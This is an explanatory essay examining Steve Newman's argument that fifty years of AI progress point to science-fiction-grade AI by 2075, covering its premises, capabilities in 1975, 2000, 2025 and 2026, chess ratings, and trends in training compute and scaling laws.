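# Could AI reach science-fiction levels within fifty years? The argument from past progress

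## The argument and what it claims

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that otherwise takes human intelligence, such as using language, recognising objects or making plans. In 1975 the best AI programs were laboratory prototypes with a few narrow skills. By 2025 the best programs could hold a conversation on almost any subject. Some people infer from the size of that change that another fifty years could bring the kind of AI found in science fiction. This is an argument by extrapolation, which means extending a trend beyond the period in which it has been observed.

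This kind of argument is older than the computer. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find it in the work of the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 took the doubling rate of coal extraction as a sign of a general law of acceleration. He later extended the law to thought and expected the rate of progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that a technological "singularity", after which human life would be unrecognisable, was inevitable. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that it would come in 2045.

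### Newman's version

Steve Newman's recent version is short enough to examine step by step. Newman co-founded Writely, the startup that became Google Docs, and is now chairman and president of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a think tank. He made the argument in *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, an essay in his newsletter, Second Thoughts. The essay has no printed date, but he cites AI models that came out in late November 2025, and a copy was circulating by early February 2026, so he published it between those dates.

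Newman compares four dates, each twenty-five years apart. The computers of 1950 ran on vacuum tubes and could not play a decent game of checkers. In 1975 rule-based programs were starting to diagnose some illnesses, though not in real clinics. By 2000 IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, and by 2025 AI systems were overtaking elite human contestants in mathematics and coding. Newman concludes that AI is nearer its finish line than its starting line. He then asks the reader to consider the jump from 1975 to 2025, and writes that after such progress it "seems difficult to claim" that another fifty years won't produce science-fiction-level AI by 2075.

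He believes progress has been accelerating, but his argument doesn't depend on that. It requires only that the next fifty years bring at least as much progress as the last fifty.

Others draw a similar conclusion from a much shorter record. In his newsletter, Import AI (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lists achievements from March 2023 onward, including passing the bar exam and a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He wants readers to feel the future that the list implies. Newman argues from a longer baseline of fifty years, and his prediction is also for a much more distant date.

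### The target

"Science-fiction-grade" is a vague phrase, and parts of old science fiction have already come true. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, judges that AI now exceeds what many earlier science-fiction writers imagined. Without a fixed definition, someone could claim that the forecast has already come true, or keep raising the standard so that it never does.

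An idea's appearance in science fiction is not evidence for or against it. *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with H. G. Wells. In a 1914 novel, Wells described an atomic bomb that burned for days. He got the general idea right, though not the details. If President Roosevelt had first met the idea in Wells's novel, he might have dismissed the letter that Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard sent him in 1939.

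Newman defines the phrase by what he calls three pillars. The first is AI that can do "pretty much anything that people can do", at least as fast and as well, including work that calls for judgement, taste and style. The second is robots that meet the same standard, or nearly, in physical tasks. The third is advances in materials and manufacturing that widen what people can do in the physical world while shrinking their environmental footprint. He labels the three together "Richter 10.0", after the forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their impact. A 10 ranks above agriculture, the Industrial Revolution and the atomic bomb. Newman counts one earlier event at that level, the rise of *Homo sapiens* to dominance on Earth.

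He rates the target so high because AI might adapt to new work faster than people can. When earlier machines took over one kind of work, people moved to another that no machine could yet do. If AI can learn new work faster than people can retrain, they will lose that option. Newman compares the change to an epidemic. A virus that infects an average of 0.9 further people per case dies out, while one that infects 1.1 can spread through a population. A small difference in AI's ability could likewise have a very large effect if it crosses a similar threshold.

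Newman's extrapolation from 1975 covers only the first pillar, since his snapshots show computers and programs. He adds robots and materials in a separate step, because he expects AI of this calibre to speed up research in those fields too. As a single target, *science-fiction-grade AI* therefore means AI that does nearly everything people can do, both mental and physical, at least as well as they do, and that speeds up science and industry.

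Two related terms are narrower. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as a capable person. Definitions vary. Fisher and Severini use the term for AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a range of tasks, while one working definition on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, is AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. None of these definitions requires a robot that can fix a pipe, so AGI could exist for years before AI reaches Newman's target.

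*Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good's 1964 description of it as an "ultraintelligent machine". Good expected such a machine to design still better ones, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." AI that only equals people would pass Newman's first test, so his target does not require superintelligence. Superintelligence may still arrive soon after human-level AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives even odds that less than four years will pass between AI in the human range and AI above the greatest human geniuses.

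### The premises

Newman does not number his steps. The inference needs four premises:

1. The change in AI between 1975 and 2025 was vast.
2. The causes of that change will persist over the next fifty years, or other causes will replace them.
3. Those causes will produce a change as large as the last one, or larger.
4. A change of that size is enough to reach science-fiction-grade AI.

His evidence for the four premises is uneven. The snapshots support the first. He supports the second by pointing to a world economy that can spare more for research and, above all, to the technology industry's commitment. Annual spending on AI is already about fifteen times the peak of the Apollo programme, by his figures, and investors have put billions of dollars into alternatives in case current methods stall. If the investment boom collapses, he expects something like the dot-com crash, which barely delayed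 the web. He notes that chipmakers have repeatedly found ways round apparent dead ends. He mostly takes the third premise to follow from the second, and he supports the fourth with his judgement that the finish line is the nearer one.

The essay gives that judgement only one sentence, but it matters more than this suggests. If the remaining progress is smaller than what AI has already made, slower progress over the next fifty years would still be enough, and the conclusion could hold even if the third premise failed. If it is far larger, even matching the progress of the past fifty years would fall short.

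### The basic measures

To test these premises, researchers need to measure AI's inputs and outputs. The basic unit of input is the *FLOP*, one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying 3.7 by 2.1. During training, an AI model learns from many examples by adjusting its internal numbers, and its *training compute* is the total number of operations this takes. If a developer runs a thousand chips for a million seconds (about eleven and a half days), and each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the training compute is 10³ × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

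An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP used three orders of magnitude more compute than one trained with 10²¹. The meaning of "a similar change" in the third premise depends on whether change is measured in absolute amounts or in orders of magnitude. If a quantity rises from a thousand to a million over one period, adding the same amount again brings it to just under two million, while multiplying by the same factor again brings it to a billion. People who extrapolate computing trends usually mean the multiplication.

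*Doubling time* is how long a steadily growing quantity takes to double. With a doubling time of T years, a quantity grows by a factor of 2 to the power t/T over t years. In his essay, Newman imagines ten thousand robots landing on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and building enough each year to double their number. Ten doublings multiply the robots by 1,024, which makes about ten million by 2065. Better technology then cuts the doubling time to six months, so the robots double twenty times in the next decade. That is roughly a millionfold increase, which makes ten trillion robots by 2075. Newman uses the scenario to show how a machine economy might grow around obstacles such as permits and labour disputes, which he agrees will slow AI "for a while". He does not offer it as a forecast.

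On the output side, a *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks for comparing AI systems. If one model solves 40 of 100 mathematics problems and its successor solves 70 of the same problems, the benchmark shows a gain. Any one benchmark covers little, so analysts also combine them. Clark's newsletter discusses an index that draws on more than forty. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given date. In December 2025 the best model that the evaluation group METR had tested was OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025). It had an even chance of completing software tasks of up to 2 hours 53 minutes, which is four times the length that OpenAI's earlier model o1 could manage, or two doublings. A year later, the same model is no longer at the frontier.

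### How strong a conclusion

Three conclusions can follow from the premises, each stronger than the last. The first is that science-fiction-grade AI is *possible* by about 2075, meaning that nobody can responsibly ignore the chance. The second is that such AI is *likely*, or more probable than not. The third is that the prospect is *hard to deny*, so anyone who rejects it owes an explanation.

The stronger conclusions require much more confidence in each premise. Suppose the first premise, which concerns the past, is true. If each of the other three has an 80% chance of holding, given those before it, the chance that all three hold is 0.8³, or about 51%, which is barely enough to call the conclusion "likely". For a 90% chance overall, each of the three needs a probability of nearly 97%. The conclusion is at least this probable, since the target might also be reached by a route that bypasses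 a failed premise, but an argument that it is "hard to deny" still leaves very little room for doubt about any premise.

Newman makes claims of all three strengths. Early on he says it is "entirely possible" that AI leaders are right about the scale of the coming change. Near the end he sees "a strong case" that people will create Richter 10.0 AI within fifty years, "conceivably much, much less", which amounts to calling it likely. In the sentence about 1975 and 2025 he uses "hard to deny", softened by "seems", but only about the AI, not the robots and the materials. The most consistent reading is that he considers the AI hard to deny and the full target likely. All of these claims are conditional on his proviso that "we don't stop the train", whether by a collective decision or through a war or disaster that breaks the supply of advanced chips.

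With that condition, he stops short of calling the outcome inevitable. Fisher and Severini distinguish "strong" believers in an AI transformation, who think, like Vinge, that it must happen, from "weak" believers, who think it probably will. Their example of the weak view is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2009 that a "posthuman" future depended on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible. He thought both conditions were likely but not certain.

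The phrase "hard to deny" also shifts the burden of proof, and people disagree about where it belongs. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, suspects that caution no longer favours long timelines, though it may have done five or ten years ago.

In the same essay, however, Newman calls predictions of massive change within the next few years unrealistic. Weeks or months earlier, in *Hyperproductivity*, Newman (2025) had described programmers who were using AI tools to improve their own AI tools. He still thought full automation of software engineering was years away, though his confidence in this was "shaken, but not yet broken". Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, takes a similar position in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). He is moderately pessimistic about the short term but "explosively bullish" about the long term.

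Newman's doubts have since weakened. In Cognitive Revolution's 2026 interview *Vibe-Coding an Attention Firewall, w/ Steve Newman, creator of The Curve*, he called the models amazing but "still far from AGI", then added that "far" "might only be like five years now". He left open whether robots would need decades more or whether superintelligent AI would quickly solve their remaining problems. Many other people's doubts weakened too. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that working AI agents were a decade away, but two months later he had never felt so far behind in his profession.

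### Where the doubts fall

Few people dispute that AI changed enormously after 1975, but some question what the change consisted of. A commenter on Newman's essay objected that its evidence was mostly about effort and test-like results. The commenter added that researchers had learned a lot about chess, but it was unclear how much they had learned about human intelligence. This objection challenges the first premise, or at least how Newman uses it.

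People who expect chips, electricity or money to run short dispute the second premise, that the causes of progress will last. So do people who expect governments, companies or the public to slow or stop AI, since the spending behind past progress was a choice. People who foresee diminishing returns can accept that the effort will continue, but they deny the third premise because they expect each further gain to take more effort than the last.

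Some people reject the fourth premise because they think nobody knows how far away the target is. Others reject it because they doubt that capable AI would quickly remake science and industry. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are, transformative but not a separate species. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) adds that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Narayanan and Kapoor could both accept a very large advance in AI itself and still reject part of Newman's target.

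The poor record of past forecasts is a reason to trust the whole chain of reasoning less, although it contradicts none of the four premises. It therefore weakens "hard to deny" the most and "possible" the least.

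## What AI could do in 1975, 2000 and 2025, and what it can do now

The first premise of the extrapolation argument is that AI changed vastly between 1975 and 2025. Newman's essay in Second Thoughts supports this with a sentence or two for each date and gives no test scores. Scores do exist for several programs of the period, and they mostly support the premise, though the size of the change depends a good deal on which ability and which years one compares.

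### 1975

The best-known medical program of the time was MYCIN. Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford built it in the early 1970s to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and recommend antibiotics. The team drew its few hundred if-then rules from specialists. A typical rule was that if an organism had a certain shape and came from a certain part of the body, then it belonged to a certain family, with a stated degree of confidence. MYCIN worked backwards from the diagnosis, asking the doctor for each fact a rule required.

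In a 1979 study, eight infectious disease specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing who or what had proposed them. They accepted 65% of the recommendations from MYCIN, a 1970s computer program, and between 42.5% and 62.5% of those from each of five Stanford medical faculty members. So the program was already about as good as the experts in one narrow area of medicine. Even so, no hospital adopted it for routine care. A consultation could take half an hour of typing, and the program's rules covered only infections.

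SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, could follow typed English about a simulated table of coloured blocks. A user could tell it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it in the box. SHRDLU worked out what "one" and "it" referred to, cleared any obstacles and could later explain why it had moved something. But its vocabulary was only a few hundred words, and its memory contained every object in its world. Nobody managed to extend the method to ordinary conversation, because each new topic needed its own hand-written knowledge. The historian Daniel Crevier wrote that the experiments of these years were fun to watch, but that their techniques were of no use beyond "carefully simplified problems in restricted areas" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016).

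In 1971 DARPA, the American military's research agency, began a five-year programme to build a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. In 1976 Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University, met the target with 1,011 words and an error rate of about 5%. It succeeded largely because its grammar was restrictive, allowing an average of only about 33 possible next words at any point in a sentence. A rival system from the firm BBN allowed nearly 200 and misunderstood more than half of its sentences.

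The applied mathematician James Lighthill gave the harshest verdict of the period in a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council. He concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact that its founders had promised. He blamed much of this on the "combinatorial explosion", the way possibilities multiply as a problem grows. A program with 30 choices at each step has 900 two-step sequences to consider, and 729 million six-step ones. Methods that worked on a table of blocks therefore broke down on anything much larger. MYCIN's meningitis test and Harpy came after his report, but neither gives much reason to revise his view of what AI was good for at the time.

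### 2000

By 2000 AI had one famous victory and several products that ordinary people used. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ over six games. It examined about 200 million positions a second on purpose-built chips, and it could only play chess.

In the same year, Dragon Systems began selling software that took dictation at normal speaking speed. It recognized tens of thousands of words and did not restrict grammar, but users first had to read aloud to it so that it could adjust to their voices. Web search had also become useful. Google's PageRank method scored each page by the links pointing to it, giving more weight to links from high-scoring pages. By mid-2000, Google's index covered about a billion pages.

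AI had also made a little progress in mathematics. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, by searching through chains of equations for several days.

By 2000, conversation programs had hardly improved. That year ALICE won the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for programs that imitate human conversation, by matching what people typed against a large stock of hand-written patterns. Programs were also still weak at Go, the East Asian board game. In 1998 a strong amateur beat one of the leading Go programs after giving it a head start of 29 stones, an enormous handicap.

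### 2025

The most obvious difference between AI in 2000 and in 2025 is fluent conversation. Early in 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a version of Alan Turing's imitation game. Judges chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When the researchers prompted OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, the judges identified it as the person 73% of the time.

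How much such a test proves is open to dispute. A commenter on Second Thoughts complained that the conversations in one widely reported test averaged about four sentences, and that the judges were psychology students with no reason to try hard. The commenter also described how two models handled a pile of handwritten documents that the commenter's father wanted to transcribe. GPT-4o, from 2024, returned gibberish, while Gemini 3, from late 2025, was accurate enough to be useful.

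In mathematics, AI systems went from silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 to gold in July 2025, according to Import AI. In 2024, specialists first translated the problems into a formal language for Google DeepMind's system, which needed up to three days for some of them and scored 28 points out of 42. A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI read the problems in ordinary English, kept to the contestants' time limit and scored 35. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems set for the world finals of the main university programming contest, one more than the best student team.

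These are contest problems, which somebody has already solved and which talented teenagers or students can finish in hours, so a sceptic in 2025 could reasonably have said that AI had become very good at exams.

### December 2026

That objection is now much weaker in mathematics. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, consists of unpublished problems that can take specialists hours or days. When it appeared in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). That month OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in the hardest tier, according to a Chinese technology news report, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (量子位, 2026).

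AI systems then moved on to problems that nobody had solved. On 6 October OpenAI published results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had posed about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. It presented 63% of these results as full solutions (about 234, or 6% of the problems posed) and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Complete computer-checked proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. They very roughly estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

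In November the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since the late 2000s. The conjecture bears on how much faster a quantum computer can answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of bits. If the computer looks at the string T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. The conjecture holds that if such a polynomial varies much from string to string, at least one bit has a sizeable influence on it. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate the quantum one by reading the most influential bit, recalculating, and repeating until the remaining bits hardly matter. So on random strings, a quantum computer cannot answer the question with exponentially fewer looks than an ordinary one needs.

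According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), PSI's research system, which ran on a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that experts have since read and understood the argument. He adds that people would very likely have found a proof with some more years. If so, the result is evidence more of AI's speed than of its ability to prove what people can't.

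The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to explain away like that. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread, in 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of 17 million lines of Lean code that he had made with the company's model Claude. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of them had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem matched the library's own statement of the hypothesis, which number theorists had already vetted. Several separate checkers then went through the proof, including two that have themselves been formally proved reliable.

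Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, a digest of reactions, contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. No one yet understands the whole argument, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The proof shows what AI can do with an expert directing it, but it is weaker evidence of what AI would have done alone.

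Two results on the speed of basic calculations followed four days later. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes roughly n³ steps, and in 1969 Volker Strassen showed that n to the power 2.81 was enough. OpenAI has now proved that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected proving that the exponent exceeds 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, perhaps the most famous open question in computer science. OpenAI also found how many linear operations are needed for the Fourier transform, a standard tool of signal processing, and improved on a method that had stood since the 1960s.

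It is easy to read too much into results on this scale. In October, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of that month's results, although he expected uses to follow once people understood the ideas. AI's mathematical skill is also uneven. In early October, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems 24 hours, with no human help, to solve ten research problems with known solutions of at most twelve pages. The best system solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. But reviewers found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten answers, and about a third of the best system's answers received negative average scores for writing.

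AI agents have also improved at programming. They now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, up from the roughly three hours METR measured late in 2025. The Riemann proof is itself software, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, judges that it is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written.

### One ability measured throughout: chess

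Chess is one of the few abilities with a numerical record covering the whole period. Players have Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, and the difference between two ratings predicts a result. If one player is D points ahead, that player's expected share of the points (a draw counts as half) is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%. The figures below are approximate, partly because American and international ratings differ slightly.

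| Year | Program | Rating | Comparable human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack VI | 1,400–1,500 | Ordinary tournament player |
| 1976 | Chess 4.5 | 1,900 | Strong club player |
| 1983 | Belle | 2,200 | Master |
| 1989 | Deep Thought | 2,550 | Grandmaster |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 2,850 | World champion |
| 2025 | Stockfish | 3,600 | None |

Deep Blue never had an official rating, so the figure is an estimate from its match against Kasparov. He was rated about 2,800, and a score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a rating nearly 60 points above the opponent's. Six games are a small sample, so Deep Blue's true rating could easily be 100 points lower or higher.

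In 1976 Chess 4.5 could have expected about one point from a hundred games against the world champion, Anatoly Karpov, who was rated about 2,700. The gap is now about as large in the other direction. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating on record, 2,882, in 2014, and going by ratings he could expect fewer than two points from a hundred games against Stockfish. Programs' ratings rose fairly steadily, by about 45 points a year between 1976 and 1997, with no sudden jump when they reached the level of masters or of the champion.

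Ratings are a less reliable measure of progress after 1997. Few strong players still play serious matches against the best programs, so programs' ratings now rest almost entirely on games between programs. Linking them to the human scale depends on old results and many assumptions, so the 750 points gained since Deep Blue are not equivalent to 750 points gained before it. Also, two programs that both play nearly perfectly will draw nearly every game, which keeps their ratings close together however much one of them improves. Organisers of computer tournaments now start games from lopsided positions to get decisive results.

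A more basic limit of the series is that it measures only chess. Chess ratings are accurate for that purpose, but for fifty years they gave almost no indication of whether a program could diagnose an illness or hold a conversation. According to a 1983 history quoted by Muehlhauser, many of the field's founders believed that whoever understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human intelligence, but Deep Blue reached the top of the scale without being able to read a sentence.

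### Why the change has no single unit

Other abilities improved in different ways. Go programs remained weak for decades, then DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in 2016. Speech recognition improved in stages. Harpy recognized only restricted sentences, dictation software came later, and in 2016 a Microsoft system transcribed recorded telephone calls about as accurately as professionals. Conversation barely improved between SHRDLU and the late 2010s, then made most of its progress in less than ten years. MYCIN had matched specialists on meningitis treatment decades before the 2016 results in Go and speech recognition.

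Average progress across these skills depends on how much weight each one gets. Someone who cares most about chess and web search would place much of the change before 2000, while someone who cares most about conversation and mathematics would place nearly all of it after 2015. Including robots that handle everyday objects and AI that exercises good judgement over long projects would lower the average.

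Even within mathematics, the unit of progress keeps changing. Olympiad points were informative until AI systems reached gold, and FrontierMath percentages until they approached 100. Neither scale can measure ability above its maximum score. Researchers now count solved open problems, but these vary enormously in difficulty. EQP's Robbins proof and Alpöge's Riemann proof each count as one, so dividing the progress of 2026 by the progress of 1996 would give a number that means little.

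This makes the third premise, that the next fifty years will bring "as much" change as the last fifty, harder to state than it looks. It doesn't undermine the first premise. The best program of 2025 was far ahead of the best of 1975 on almost every ability we have records for, so the direction and rough scale of the change don't depend on how we weigh the different abilities.

### Whether 1975 is a fair starting point

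Many histories date the first "AI winter", a period of low funding and low confidence, to about 1973. DARPA reduced its spending on AI, and the British government decided, based on the Lighthill report, to end support for AI research at all but two universities. If 1975 was a low point, measuring from there could exaggerate AI's progress, just as measuring from the bottom of a crash can exaggerate an investment's return.

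It is less certain that there was an AI winter in this period than its reputation suggests. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser quotes, considered roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because hopes for practical applications kept overall funding up. Danny Hillis, later a designer of parallel computers, remembered MIT's AI laboratory being in a state of "explosive growth" in 1974. The problems looked harder to him only when he returned as a graduate student a few years later.

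More importantly, the comparison with a share-price crash doesn't fit, because programs don't lose abilities when their funders lose interest. Expectations had fallen by 1975, but SHRDLU could still stack its blocks, MYCIN was new, and chess programs were stronger than ever. Moving the start to 1967 or 1983 would shift the chess rating by a few hundred points out of a total rise of about 1,700. It would make no visible difference to open-ended conversation, which no program could manage at any of these dates.

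The choice of end date matters much more. Someone making the same argument in 2014, looking back over almost forty years, could have cited chess, dictation, web search and some early success at recognising objects in photographs, but not a program that discussed any subject on request, or even one that beat professionals at Go. The record would have looked like a collection of specialised tools, and it would have convinced few readers that AI could reach science-fiction levels. An argument made today can add the Riemann hypothesis, and looks stronger than Newman's did a year ago. The fifty-year comparison is therefore persuasive mostly because of roughly its last ten years, and anyone who bases a forecast on it has to explain what changed in those years.

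## What drove fifty years of progress

The most measurable change in those years was the increase in computing used for each system. Unlike MYCIN and SHRDLU, most of today's systems learn from examples, and learning can make use of far more computing than hand-written rules can. Cheaper hardware, larger budgets and longer training runs raised training compute, while researchers found better methods and prepared better data, which got more out of each operation.

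### The record of training compute

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of 121 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Each system had to learn, advance the state of the art and be notable in some way, such as having more than 1,000 citations. Training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months before about 2010, and every 4 to 9 months afterwards. They also saw a separate group of very large systems built by big companies from late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo. These systems initially used 100 to 1,000 times as much training compute as the rest, and that amount doubled about every ten months.

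Growth has stayed fast since then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts it at fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

With round doubling times of 20 months before 2010 and 6 months after, the total for the fifty years is easy to work out:

- From 1975 to 2010 there are 420 months, or 21 doublings, and 2²¹ is about 2 million.
- From 2010 to 2025 there are 180 months, or 30 doublings, and 2³⁰ is about a billion.
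- Together they make 51 doublings, a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁵, or 15 orders of magnitude.

The figure is larger if we measure growth up to the largest known training run. The trend line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to the early systems passes through about 2 × 10⁸ FLOP in 1975. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 10¹⁸ times as much. The sum is three orders of magnitude lower because it follows typical notable systems rather than extreme ones like Grok 4.

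The 1975 figure is uncertain, since the data include only 19 systems from before 2010 and the best-known AI programs of the 1970s did no learning. But 2 × 10⁸ operations is plausible for the machines of the day. MYCIN ran on a PDP-10, which executed fewer than a million instructions a second and would have taken several minutes to do that many operations. In a week, such a machine could have done roughly a thousand times as many. Comparing that hypothetical maximum with Grok 4 brings the answer back to about 15 orders of magnitude.

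Epoch AI has published estimates for hundreds of systems since 2010. A few of them show how steep the later part of the climb was:

| Year | System | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Typical learning program, from the fitted line | 2 × 10⁸ |
| 2012 | AlexNet, which recognised objects in photographs | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| 2016 | AlphaGo, the version that beat Lee Sedol | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| 2020 | GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI | 3.1 × 10²³ |
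| 2023 | GPT-4, its successor | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

### Cheaper chips, then bigger budgets

Before 2010, training compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. A research group could therefore train larger systems each year without spending more. At that pace, training compute would have doubled nine times in the fifteen years after 2010, a factor of 512, but it doubled 30 times. The extra 21 doublings multiplied it by about another 2 million, as much as it had grown in the 35 years before 2010. According to Epoch AI, most of the growth since 2010 came from increased spending.

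Epoch AI has also broken down the growth since 2018. Each year, developers used 1.69 times as many chips, ran them for 1.53 times as long, and got 1.41 times as much speed from each chip. Because these factors multiply, their shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale. More chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%.

The result is similar when measured in money. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and the price-performance of AI chips (the operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys) has improved by 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the observed fivefold growth. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for roughly three-quarters of that growth. The two rates cover different periods, so this is only a rough split.

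Spending on AI was small until recently. Max Roser's *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development* (Our World in Data, 2023) shows that corporate investment in AI, adjusted for inflation, was about 30 times larger in 2021 than in 2013, and that the number of AI publications had doubled in about a decade. Anthropic alone spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

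### How computing turns into capability

A language model trains by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. Each token costs about six operations per parameter, so a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text needs about

C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, in line with the table. More computing therefore buys a bigger model, more text, or both.

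The model's prediction error, called its *loss*, measures how little probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.0 means the model typically gave that token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 1.5 means about 22%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and found that loss falls very regularly as computing increases. When developers divide the computing well between model size and data, the relation is

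L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05,

where C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and on how it is cut into tokens. Ten times the computing multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Starting from a loss of 3.0, a tenfold increase brings it to 2.67, a hundredfold increase to 2.38 and a thousandfold increase to 2.12. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the computing, about a million-fold. Each equal percentage improvement costs the same *multiple* of computing, so the price in operations keeps climbing.

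No amount of computing can bring the loss to zero, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, therefore gives the law with a floor:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^−α.

Here L∞ is the unavoidable error, and only the part above it shrinks. Researchers disagree about the exponent α, and small differences in it greatly change how much computing is needed. One recent set of experiments produced 0.093, which means that halving the avoidable error takes about 1,700 times as much computing. A 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, which used different text and tokens, found 0.154, at which about 90 times as much is enough. These laws summarise measurements over a limited range, and the same slope may not continue beyond it.

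Kaplan and colleagues found that enlarging only the model, or only the training text, soon brings diminishing returns. They advised increasing the text about fivefold for every eightfold increase in model size. Hoffmann's team found that the two should grow in equal proportion, and later work traced Kaplan's advice partly to the small models his team had tested. So for a while developers may have been training models that were too big for their data.

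The formula predicts a model's loss, but not the loss at which a model will start to write working programs or prove theorems. Developers mostly find that out by testing. But because loss fell so regularly, companies had a reason to pay for the next, larger run before they knew exactly what the model would be able to do.

### How researchers measure better methods

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same result with less computing. If new methods let a developer match last year's model with a third of the operations, the efficiency gain is threefold. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by this gain. If training compute also grows fivefold that year, effective compute grows fifteenfold.

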